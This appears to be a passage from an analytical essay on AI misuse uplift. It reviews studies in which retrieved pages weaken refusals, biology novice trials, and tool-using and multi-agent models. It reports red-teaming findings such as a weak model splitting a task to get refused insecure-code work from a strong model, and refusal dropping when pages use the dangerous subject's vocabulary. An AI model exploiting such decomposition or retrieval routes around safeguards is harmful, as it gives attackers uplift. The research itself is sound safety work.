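To estimate what each model already knew, the researchers removed its tendency to refuse and made the same request without a page. If the answer scored 3 or more, they counted the model as having the knowledge. For the 14-billion-parameter model, answers with an opposing page averaged 4.15 on the 27 requests where it had the knowledge and 2.25 on the other 73. For the smaller model, the averages were 3.73 and 2.40. An average near 2 is close to what the scoring guide calls a partial refusal, such as a warning or some general remarks. This gives the ignorance argument some support, since a model that lacked the knowledge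 usually had little to add to a page that also lacked it.

Some requests, however, get high scores with or without a page. Once the researchers allowed for this, the link between knowledge and harm remained clear for the larger model but not for the smaller one. In most of the cases where the opposing page raised the smaller model's score, the model supposedly lacked the knowledge. The percentages that Nawal and colleagues give work out to 19 such cases, against 7 where it had the knowledge. One reason is that its answers to familiar requests were already harmful without a page, which left less room for an increase. But that doesn't explain how the model produced harmful answers in the 19 cases, when neither the page nor, apparently, its weights contained them.

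The scoring probably explains this. GPT-4o judged how fully an answer complied with the request, not whether it was correct, so confident but invented instructions could score 5. False propaganda could too, and it takes fluent writing but hardly any knowledge. Many of the 320 requests were of this kind, such as those for disinformation, harassment or copyrighted text. In some of these categories, a model may cause harm through fluency alone, so the ignorance argument hardly applies. In technical subjects, an ignorant model that complies may produce only nonsense, which would score as harmful here without being useful to an attacker.

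In a last experiment, the researchers looked at why opposing pages weaken refusal. They estimated the probability that the 14-billion-parameter model would begin its answer with words of refusal. It was 92 per cent with no page and 30 per cent with an opposing page. When they replaced that page's terms for the dangerous subject with neutral ones but kept the warnings, the probability rose to 81 per cent. The subject's vocabulary seems to prompt the model to continue on that subject, and the page's disapproval does little to prevent it. They ran this test on 50 requests per model where an opposing page had raised the score, which seems inconsistent with the 26 and 28 such requests they count elsewhere, so it is unclear exactly how they chose the 50.

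### What the page supplies and what the model supplies

The two main studies got different overall results when they gave models related pages that lacked the answer. In RAG-Safety-Bench, such pages left the harmfulness of most models near its usual level or below it, while Nawal and colleagues found an increase on average. Three models were tested in both studies, with similar results. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear increase in harmful answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B showed one. Indira Saravanan and Fraser describe a case in which Qwen refused a question when it was given no documents. When given related pages, it wrote that they did not contain the information and then answered from its weights. The averages differ partly because four of the eight models that Nawal and colleagues tested were versions of Qwen 2.5. The instructions also differed, as one study told the models to use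 only the documents and the other asked for an answer "based on the content".

The rest of the evidence is consistent when we consider where the answer is. The table lists the possibilities for a model that doesn't refuse.

| | The model has the knowledge in its weights | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **The page contains the answer** | It can answer from either source | It can relay the answer from the page |
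| **The page is on the subject but lacks the answer** | It can fill the gap from its weights, and the page may make it less likely to refuse | It can only report that the answer is missing, or invent one |

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can relay an answer from retrieved text but cannot supply one that the text leaves out. The best evidence that it can relay answers comes from the filtered models in Deep Ignorance, which did not learn the subject in training. The best evidence that it has little to add comes from the larger Qwen model, which scored low on requests where it lacked the knowledge.

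These results support the earlier conclusion that premise 1 fails for copying and summarising. The experiments are weaker evidence about troubleshooting or adapting a method, because they all asked for one answer at a time and most supplied the page. None of them had a weak model run its own searches on a dangerous subject and then checked whether the result would work. Until an experiment does, the poor scores with mixed passages and with the search tool are a reason to expect a weak model to do worse alone than with a page chosen by a researcher. A threat-aware user who can choose the right page removes much of that disadvantage.

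None of the experiments separately measured hazard recognition either, though the retrieved page can affect that too. If the searching assistant had found the Canadian government's page instead of the unsafe recipe, it could have relayed the warning just as easily, even though it had not known of the danger before searching.

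## Whether a weak model adds anything to a search engine

A small model that answers a harmful question from a page in its context passes on dangerous information, but the page was already public. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models did well on biology questions when given the right abstract, raise this objection to their own result in a footnote. They argue that if a model can look up harmful information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model probably gives little uplift.

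This reply gives up part of the ignorance argument. A defender who makes it no longer needs premise 1, and can accept that a conduit sometimes hands over a complete method it has never stored, because the claim is now that the person would have had the method anyway. Whether the model recognises the hazard no longer matters either, since a model that recognised the danger in a public page and passed it on regardless would add just as little. The reply therefore shows at most that failing to recognise a hazard makes little difference when the model only relays what anyone can find, not that the failure is reassuring.

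### What the reply assumes

Uplift is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with internet and model) − P(success with internet alone)

Each P is the probability that a particular kind of person completes a particular task within a particular time. The reply that these two probabilities are nearly equal for a conduit is true if the person, working alone, would find the page, understand it and have the patience to follow it. A microbiologist looking for a fact about botulism meets all three conditions. A beginner with the same internet access may meet none of them.

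Most obviously, a model that acts only as a conduit for information can save the user time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a 20 per cent chance of success at each attempt and time for two attempts, which gives a 36 per cent chance that at least one works. An assistant that halves the time each attempt takes, without making any attempt more likely to succeed, allows four attempts and raises the chance to 59 per cent. The extra attempts help only if the person notices each failure and does something different the next time. Someone who keeps misunderstanding the instructions will fail on every attempt.

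A model that relays search results can also pick one page from the dozens returned. A weak model is unlikely to do this well, since the small models in the retrieval experiments struggled when the answer was mixed with distracting passages. A model can also translate the best page if it is in a language the person can't read, but free translation websites already do this, so the model adds little.

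Plain explanation is probably worth more. A beginner can ask what a word means and then ask follow-up questions, which a web page doesn't allow. But a weak model will explain common words well and specialist ones badly, and the beginner needs help with the specialist ones.

A weak model could make someone more or less persistent than a search engine would. It can answer any number of questions and break a long job into small steps for someone who would otherwise have given up. But *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which participants did better at arithmetic and reading comprehension while they had the AI. After about ten minutes of help, those who lost access to it did worse than people who had never had it, and gave up more often. If the same is true of longer projects,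 someone who relies on a weak model may stop at the first problem it can't solve, where a person used to searching alone would have kept looking.

People now often have AI as well as search engines, and a person with a weak model can usually get access to a stronger one. The weak model then adds even less than it would to a search engine alone, except where the stronger model refuses to answer.

### Errors that nobody catches

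A model that passes on information without understanding it can also do damage. In an example with invented numbers, a task has ten independent steps, all of which must be right, and a person using only the internet gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. That person completes the task 10.7 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of ten). An assistant then raises the success rate on three of the steps to 95 per cent.

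| | Three steps the model helps with | Other seven steps | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 80% | 80% | 10.7% |
| Model helps with three steps | 95% | 80% | 18.0% |
| Model helps with three steps and adds unnoticed errors elsewhere | 95% | 75% | 11.4% |

In the middle row the uplift is about seven percentage points, which makes the person two-thirds more likely to succeed. In the last row it is less than one point. Gaining 15 points on three steps is almost cancelled out by losing five points on each of the other seven, because there are more of them. If the model's errors lowered the success rate on each of those seven steps to 74 per cent, the person would do better without the model.

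A person ends up in the middle row or the last one depending on whether anybody notices the mistakes. An expert who reads that the garlic can stay on the counter will object, but a beginner won't, and a model without knowledge of botulism can't correct the mistake if the beginner asks whether the answer is right. Web pages contain errors too, and the 80 per cent already allows for those. But a person who reads the page itself also sees things a summary may drop, such as a comment from someone who fell ill.

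### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest test of these probabilities with real equipment, conducted in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen for dangerous requests.

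Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was relatively safe and cannot multiply on its own. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

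The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The uplift was −1.4 percentage points, a difference of one person, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

But finer measures tended to favour the group with models, which had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group also had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range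 ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

The trial was too small to settle much about its main measure. Its planners had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12 and 27 per cent. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also explains that success on the whole sequence is the product of success on its parts, so improvements in the parts may not show in a group of 76 people, where one or two lucky participants can change the result.

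However, multiplying the internet group's success rates on the three core tasks (55, 18 and 12 per cent) gives 1.2 per cent, far below the 6.6 per cent who finished. People who succeeded at one task were often the ones who succeeded at the others, and nobody could try to produce the virus before they had grown cells successfully. The ten-step example leaves out these links between tasks, so it shows how small errors accumulate but would understate how often able people finish a long task.

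### Why the models helped so little

Many of the people who failed to assemble DNA had used the wrong materials or method, although the low success rates at first looked like a matter of manual skill. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials for the task, 56 appeared to have asked for the right ones, yet only 12 completed it. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people had requested several items, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41 per cent) did, compared with the 21 per cent suggested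 by the earlier count.

The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to choose, and the beginners did not know enough to notice. One would expect a language model to be most useful at this step, since it is done at a computer. Hong and colleagues had seen a sign of this problem, as people with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to get them right.

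Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This is good evidence for the defender's side, because a video of someone's hands shows what a text model can't convey, and people can find the video with a search engine alone. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

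These were among the strongest models available in mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials could find more uplift. A weak model released today may well still make these mistakes, especially in technical work where the answer isn't on any web page.

### Questions at a computer

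In the same month, researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, published a study that found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, using eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants, from backgrounds such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task under one condition. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Without models, participants could use the ordinary web with AI features switched off. With models, they could also use several leading ones at once, including one that searches the web and writes research reports.

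The odds of being right were 4.16 times as high for people with models as for those with the internet alone. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with the internet alone and just over 17 per cent with models, a little more than three times as high. The beginners with models outscored experts using the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

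The internet-only group's score weakens the argument that people can search for themselves. These participants had the whole public web and hours to use it, and they still got about 19 answers in 20 wrong. Beginners may be unable to find or use public facts, particularly when a question requires combining several of them. But the models that raised scores had a great deal of biology in their weights and could reason with it. The study is strong evidence that such models give uplift on this kind of question, but it provides little evidence about a model that acts only as a conduit.

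On most of the question sets, the models also did better on their own than the people using them. In one test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49 per cent and beginners with models scored 25 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred to the models tended to get better results. Deferring makes sense when the model is right more often than the person, but a beginner who deferred to a weak model would adopt its errors along with its help. The models did help with checking, since answers written with them corrected major errors more often, although the size of that effect is very uncertain.

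The exception among the eight sets was a long virology exercise, on which models made no clear difference. The group with the internet alone averaged 0.582 and the group with models 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, which turned a search problem into a reading problem. If they are right, even strong models added nothing measurable once people had the right document, and a weak one should add no more. This is a single set of tasks, though, and part of the instructions was accidentally missing from the version participants received. A model might also still help a beginner in ordinary life, who has to find the paper first.

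### How both results can be right

The laboratory trial and the computer study measured success at different tasks. In the computer study, experts had already written the questions in the proper technical terms, so a participant could copy one into a model and get a useful reply. In the laboratory, participants had to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues point out that beginners often can't recognise a wrong suggestion or ask a sharper question, as an expert can. The same model can therefore look much more useful when it answers an expert's question than when a beginner uses it.

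The two studies also differed in how much one error affected the result. In the computer study, a wrong answer affected the score for that question only. In the laboratory, one wrong choice of materials ruined everything that depended on it, and the main measure gave no partial credit. A model that is often right and sometimes badly wrong can therefore help people a great deal with separate questions and hardly at all with a long chain of work. The laboratory results fit this, with small gains on most individual steps and none on the full sequence.

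The notebook analysis found much of the trouble in a step that involved no manual work, while the clearest gain in the laboratory came in growing cells, which takes careful manual technique. So the models' usefulness did not depend simply on whether a task was mental or manual. Models could give step-by-step instructions for a routine procedure, but did worse when the answer depended on analysing the participant's particular materials. In the terms used earlier, they were better at carrying out than at adapting, and carrying out is also where a conduit ought to be least bad.

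### Older trials, weaker models

Earlier trials found less. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, an OpenAI test with 100 participants found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain over the internet alone in the accuracy of answers about biological threats, and the gain was not statistically significant. A RAND exercise found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that people drew up with and without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the human trials from 2023 to 2026, including two more, by Anthropic, that found no significant uplift. One tested Claude 3 with 30 experts, and the other was a laboratory test with eight people.

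The same list includes a 2025 controlled trial of two Anthropic models. It gives uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for the larger Opus 4, with no significance test. Together, the trials suggest that the less a model knows, the less it adds to the internet, as a defender of the ignorance argument would predict. A new model with GPT-4's abilities would count as weak today, so the test with 100 people is probably the closest there is to a trial of a weak model. But GPT-4 knew far more than the small open models in the retrieval experiments, and small trials with no significant result are compatible with real but modest effects.

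The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from November describes a newer trial that asked beginners to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper. Ten used Beam, which was about to be released, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The report concludes that neither model gives beginners material uplift. The scores suggest that beginners made almost no progress with either model, but the trial had no group with the internet alone, so it could not measure uplift as the formula defines it. Also, when nearly everyone scores zero, a test can't distinguish a model that helps a little from one that doesn't help at all.

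### The missing comparison

All of these trials used models among the better ones of their time. No published trial seems to have compared people who have a weak model and a search engine with people who have only the search engine, on any task that stands in for serious harm. The nearest work uses harmless tasks. In *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026), 80 students worked in pairs on four search tasks, using Google for one and a different AI agent for each of the others. Students using an agent could not switch to another search tool, so the study compares agents with a search engine, whereas uplift depends on what a person gains by having both.

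A trial that could settle whether a weak model adds anything to a search engine would have three groups: one using a search engine with its AI features blocked, one using the same search engine and a weak model that can also search, and one using the search engine and one of the best models available. The third group is a check on the task. If even the best model made no difference, the task would probably be too hard or too easy to show whether the weak one helps. Each group should include both beginners and people with some training, because trained people are better able to spot the model's mistakes and may benefit from the time it saves.

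The task should be harmless but long, with results that judges can measure without knowing who produced them. For example, participants could devise a way to preserve several low-acid vegetables safely. Nobody would eat the food, but laboratory staff could test the acidity of each jar and check the storage instructions against published standards. The judges would score every step as well as the final product. Researchers would then search the conversations for errors that the model introduced and the participant missed, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. They could also record whether the model mentioned botulism before anyone asked, so that the study measured both hazard recognition and uplift with the same participants and jars.

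Scoring the steps is essential because a trial that counted only complete successes would need far more people. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10.7 to 18.0 per cent, at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 365 people in each group, nearly five times as many as in the laboratory trial. To detect a rise from 10.7 to 11.4 per cent, they would need about 31,000 in each group. They would need considerably fewer if each person did some tasks with the model and some without, as in Zhang and colleagues' smaller group.

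The researchers would also have to say in advance how much uplift would matter. A finding of "no significant difference" would not be enough to support the reply, because a small trial can produce that result whether or not the weak model helps. If the agreed limit were five percentage points, the evidence would support the reply only if the whole plausible range for the weak model's uplift fell below five. If the whole range were above five, the evidence would refute the reply for that kind of person and task. If the range included five, a larger trial would be needed.

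Staffing is a bigger obstacle to such a trial than cost. One of the organisers of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million, roughly what some multiple-choice biology tests cost to develop. Most of that was fixed, and once participants are in place it is straightforward to give them another model, though a separate group for a weak model would still need its own participants. Preparing and running the trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. A weak model is in some ways easier to test, because the question about it does not go out of date each time a better model appears.

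## Code, specialist tools and work divided among agents

The objection that a person could have found the same page without the model applies only to information that is already on a page. Many assistants can also run a program to get a result that nobody has written down, use specialist software, or pass part of a job to another model. An ordinary web search would not return the results of this work, and a weak model may understand them no better than it understands a page it has fetched.

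### Running a program

A cook leaves a large pot of stock at 80 °C in a 20 °C kitchen. After an hour it has cooled to 65 °C, and the cook wants to know when it will reach 30 °C. Under the simplest law of cooling, the temperature gap between the stock and the room shrinks by the same proportion every hour, here a quarter, so the stock takes a little over six hours in total. A small language model may well get this calculation wrong without tools, but if it can write a few lines of code for a computer to run, the arithmetic will be right.

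A program that calculates how long stock takes to cool contains nothing about bacteria, which multiply in stock that stays warm for hours. A model that knows nothing about food safety can therefore give the cook a correct time and no warning. Running the program doesn't show whether its formula suits the food. A thick stew cools unevenly, so the same program would produce a precise but wrong figure without any error message.

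Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, proved that running code strictly expands what a language model can do, because some ways of solving a problem are impossible or impractically long in text alone. They also found that a model was much more likely to get at least one right answer to a difficult mathematics problem in a given number of attempts when it had a Python interpreter.

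Repeated attempts are useful only if there is a way to tell a good answer from a bad one. If a weak model writes a working program one time in ten, 20 independent attempts give an 88 per cent chance that at least one works, and running the programs will often show which ones do. A cook can't sort jars of garlic oil this way, because the contaminated ones look, smell and taste normal.

Very small models can learn to work through tools. Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to repair faulty Python code through a tool that reported its new state after every action. That took special training, and a small model without it might not manage the task. The benefit of using tools also depends on the problem. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) compared four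 types of mathematics problem and found that code hardly helped with geometry.

*E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday product tasks, found that one block of code could replace a long series of tool calls without loss of accuracy. Fewer calls mean fewer chances for a mistake. But the test included some of the strongest models of mid-2026, and a weak model would be more likely to get the code wrong.

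### Tools that hold the expertise

Food companies use software to predict how fast bacteria will grow in a product. One such tool, ComBase, draws on more than 50,000 growth curves from 26,000 experimental conditions, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Generative Science of Food Formulation* (2026). The user enters values such as temperature, acidity and water activity (a measure of how much of the water in a food is available to microbes). A weak model could take these values from a recipe, call the tool and report the prediction, even if it could not predict bacterial growth itself.

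A defender of the ignorance argument can point out that the cook could have used ComBase directly. When a model uses a specialist tool, the fair comparison is therefore with a person who has the internet and the same software. The model adds the step of turning a plain question into the right inputs, which saves a food scientist a minute or two but may be the only thing a beginner lacks.

Tools also make mistakes that their users can't detect. *Biological Control of Listeria monocytogenes Growth in Fermented Buttermilk Enriched with Microfiltration Retentate* compared ComBase's predictions with measurements for *Listeria*, a bacterium that causes serious food poisoning. The tool predicted growth in buttermilk at every temperature tested from 5 to 15 °C, but the measured numbers fell. One likely reason is that the inputs did not describe the live cultures in fermented milk, which can suppress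 other bacteria. This error was on the cautious side, but an AI model with no knowledge of microbiology would have been just as likely to pass on an error in the other direction.

Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, built an agent with many chemistry tools and found that it did not consistently beat the same language models without tools. After reviewing the errors with a chemist, they concluded that specialised tasks need specialised tools, while exam-style questions depend more on reasoning correctly with chemical knowledge.

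*ChemGraph* (Pham, Tanikanti and Keçeli, 2025) connected language models to software that simulates molecules and can calculate, for example, how much heat a reaction gives off. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were right more than 87 per cent of the time on most tasks that needed up to four tool calls. On the simplest task, converting a molecule's name into a standard code for its structure, Haiku did worse than the other models because it didn't always use the tool. It once assumed the tool would not accept a long systematic name, and at other times it tried to work out the structure itself. On the two hardest tasks, which needed 9 to 12 calls, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 17 and 20 per cent, while the larger GPT-4o stayed above 83 per cent. Both models had the same tools, so most of the gap came from how well each could keep track of a long job.

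### Small and large models with the same tools

If the expertise were entirely in the tools, a small model with tools would do as well as a large one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores, with and without tools, for two open models of about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents*, gave nine open models descriptions of software faults and asked them to find the code that needed changing. The table shows the OpenAI models at their highest reasoning setting and, from Bellam's study, the 4- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

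| Task | Smaller model, no tools | Smaller model, tools | Larger model, no tools | Larger model, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (AIME 2025) | 91.7 | 98.7 | 92.5 | 97.9 |
| Very hard questions in many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) | 10.9 | 17.3 | 14.9 | 19.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5 | 74.2 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Finding the code to change | 11.4 | 21.4 | 28.9 | 31.4 |

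In the last row, "no tools" means only basic text search and file reading. The smaller model gained more from tools than the larger one on every task. With tools, it outscored the larger model without tools on the mathematics contest and the very hard questions. It remained well behind on graduate-level science, which fits Yu and colleagues' conclusion about exam questions.

Bellam had preregistered the hypothesis that the 4-billion-parameter model with tools would come within five points of the 32-billion-parameter model without them. On a larger set of 1,250 tasks, the smaller model came 4.6 points behind, but the margin of error extended past five, so the hypothesis failed. The most useful tool was a code search engine that itself relied on a small language model, so some of the gain came from a second model's knowledge.

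Bellam also tested how well models use an answer when they have it. In some runs, the first search result included the right code among irrelevant lines. After allowing for how often each model would have found the code anyway, this result turned a failure into a success about 9 per cent of the time for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 24 per cent for one with 4 billion and 40 per cent for one with 32 billion. When a fake tool returned random code, two of the small models did worse than with no extra tools. Even a model that only passes on information has to pick out the useful parts, and the weakest models do this badly.

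*AgentFloor* (2026) tested 16 open models and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 30 tasks of increasing difficulty. The open models were statistically equivalent to GPT-5 on tasks that needed a single tool. GPT-5 was better at planning long jobs with constraints that applied throughout, but no model did this reliably enough for practical use. Weak models therefore perform most like strong ones when someone else has done the planning.

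### Missing expertise and missing context

An orchestrator can do that planning and hand out the parts. Suppose one is developing a garlic oil to sell, and asks a model only which kind of lid seals a jar most tightly. A model that had never learned about botulism would probably just compare lids, since a tight seal is normally a good thing. A model that could explain botulism in detail would probably do the same, because it hasn't been told that the jar will hold garlic oil.

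If the orchestrator adds that the jar holds raw garlic in oil and will stand on a shelf, the strong model can recognise the hazard, but the weak one may still miss it. The weak model would also need information about the risk of botulism, which a retrieved page might supply.

The ignorance argument is that a model's failure to recognise a hazard is a sign that it can't give dangerous help. This inference fails when the model has seen only a fragment of the request. In another example with invented numbers, a strong model can help with 900 of a thousand dangerous requests, but it misses the hazard in 900 because the orchestrator passes on only harmless-looking parts. The model can then help with at least 800 of the 900 requests whose hazard it misses, or at least 89 per cent. The share was 1.7 per cent for the weak model without tools in the earlier example.

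Even if the argument applies only to weak models, a weak model that works alongside a strong one can draw on the strong one's ability. A developer who sees only that a model raised no concern also can't tell whether it lacked the ability to recognise a hazard or the information it needed. A fairer objection is that somebody has to split the task, and dividing a difficult project into the right parts takes much of the expertise that the person was supposed to lack.

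### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) extend the point about missing context to misuse in general. They argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it, and that a person with bad intentions can hide that use from the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message that leads the reader to a harmful web page or attachment. "Phishing emails are just regular emails", they write, because the malicious part is behind the link, where the model can't see it. A model could avoid writing them only by refusing to write emails at all. It also can't tell whether a question is someone's homework. They conclude that developers can't leave decisions about misuse to models, and that defences must be mainly outside the models.

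A model may often fail to recognise misuse because the user left relevant information out of the request. In those cases, a more knowledgeable model would miss the hazard too, so the failure is weak evidence of what the model knows.

Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. They say it applies less strongly to accidents, and that studying models themselves makes sense when the worry is that people rely on bad medical or legal advice. They also accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should always refuse to produce it. The cook who asks about keeping garlic on the shelf isn't hiding anything, and a better-informed model would have caught that mistake.

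Safety engineers have long held a similar view of other software. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites the engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without reference to the setting in which it runs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* applies this argument to language models because prompts, retrieval, tool interfaces and users' workflows strongly affect what a model does. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the harm from an unsafe action depends on its setting. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

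*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, disputes the claim that AI safety is not a model property. It argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Everyday products support this view, since regulators rightly care how safe aeroplanes and medicines themselves are in ordinary use, even though people can misuse them.

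Another objection is that a model can infer some of what a user leaves out. The LessWrong writer who called this "model inference" expected more capable models to do it better. Agents that work in someone's files and email for days also receive far more context than the chatbots of 2024 did. An orchestrator can still withhold the decisive information, but may reveal it through carelessness.

Inability, which the safety cases described earlier often rely on, is perhaps the kind of safety that most plausibly belongs to the model itself. If a model is so weak that no realistic tools or partners could make it useful for a certain harm, it is safe from that kind of misuse in almost any setting. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't refute this, because it concerns what a model can judge, not what it can do.

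### A weak model with a strong partner

Jones and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, alone and in combination, on 300 tasks that asked for a working program with a particular security flaw. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the weak model, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then one of the strongest available, each succeeded on about 3 per cent or less when working alone, but together they succeeded on 43 per cent. Opus refused every one of these requests when it worked alone, and the combined result did not require anyone to bypass its safeguards.

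The 43 per cent came from the pairing with the largest gain. The table shows the results for each of the five weak models working with Opus. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the success rate among the tasks that the weak model did not refuse.

| Weak model | Best result alone (%) | With Opus (%) | Refused when paired (%) | Success when it did not refuse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
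| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 10 | 45 | 18 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 4 | 84 | 25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3 | 43 | 2 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25 | 31 | 0 | 31 |

Llama 2 13B reached only 4 per cent with the same strong partner, mostly because it refused tasks. The weak model's ability also seems to limit the pair, because among the tasks that the Llama models did not refuse, success rose with the size of the model. The two Mistral models could already do about a quarter of the tasks alone, so a partner raised their scores by a smaller proportion.

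The results are approximate. Another language model, GPT-4, judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw, and a model also wrote the tasks. Jones and colleagues say that some of them struggled to judge the programs without a model's help. On a second set of harder tasks, the best pair reached 22 per cent, against 11 per cent for the best single model.

Later studies of harmless tasks have found large gains from dividing the work, even without a stronger partner. Pham and colleagues repeated their two hardest chemistry tasks with three kinds of agent, one to plan, one to make the tool calls and one to combine the results. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 17 to 77 per cent on one task and from 20 to 93 per cent on the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku also improved, to 90 and 97 per cent. The open model Qwen2.5-14B gained little, because it kept making mistakes in the individual tool calls.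 Each task had only ten reactions, but the researchers repeated the runs three times.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) proposes measuring such effects by dividing the group's error rate by that of a single agent. A result above 1 means working together adds errors. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures work out at about 0.28 and 0.09, so splitting up the chemistry tasks removed most of its errors.

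### Long chains of steps

Dividing a task into more steps also creates more chances to fail, as in the earlier ten-step example. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how sensitive long tasks are to small error rates. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the number of steps that a model can complete with a 50 per cent chance of no mistake is

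number of steps ≈ ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*)

At 99 per cent accuracy per step this gives about 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent about 690.

The experiment required no knowledge or planning. The models had a list of words with a number for each, and on every turn they received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, by turn 15 the best of those that answered without first writing out their reasoning, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of a correct total. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones. The models also became more likely to make a mistake once their own earlier mistakes were in the context, so the simple formula overestimates their accuracy. Models that reasoned first did not have this problem, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps.

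The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes more than a million moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completed it without a mistake using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Fresh agents voted on each move until one answer was three votes ahead. The system discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often contained errors.

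If a single wrong answer competes with the right one, and the agents' errors are independent, the chance that the right one wins is

*p*³ ÷ (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³)

where *p* is the chance that one agent is right. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time becomes a group that is right about 98 per cent of the time, and the ten-step task would succeed about 86 per cent of the time instead of 10.7. But if *p* is 40 per cent, the group is right only 23 per cent of the time. Voting corrects occasional slips, and makes things worse where the model is usually wrong. A group of agents that all believe garlic in oil can stay on the shelf will agree on it quickly.

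Meyerson and colleagues also gave every agent the strategy for the puzzle, and each move had one correct answer. Few real projects come with a complete strategy and a million separate moves. *LEAD* (2026) supports the idea that isolating the steps does more to make long work reliable than shortening the text a model has to handle.

The ignorance argument is therefore weakest for computer tasks that split into small parts, where a tool or a stronger model supplies the expertise and a quick test shows whether each part worked. Writing software often fits this description, as do calculations and routine simulations. The insecure programs in the study by Jones and colleagues came from short tasks of this kind.

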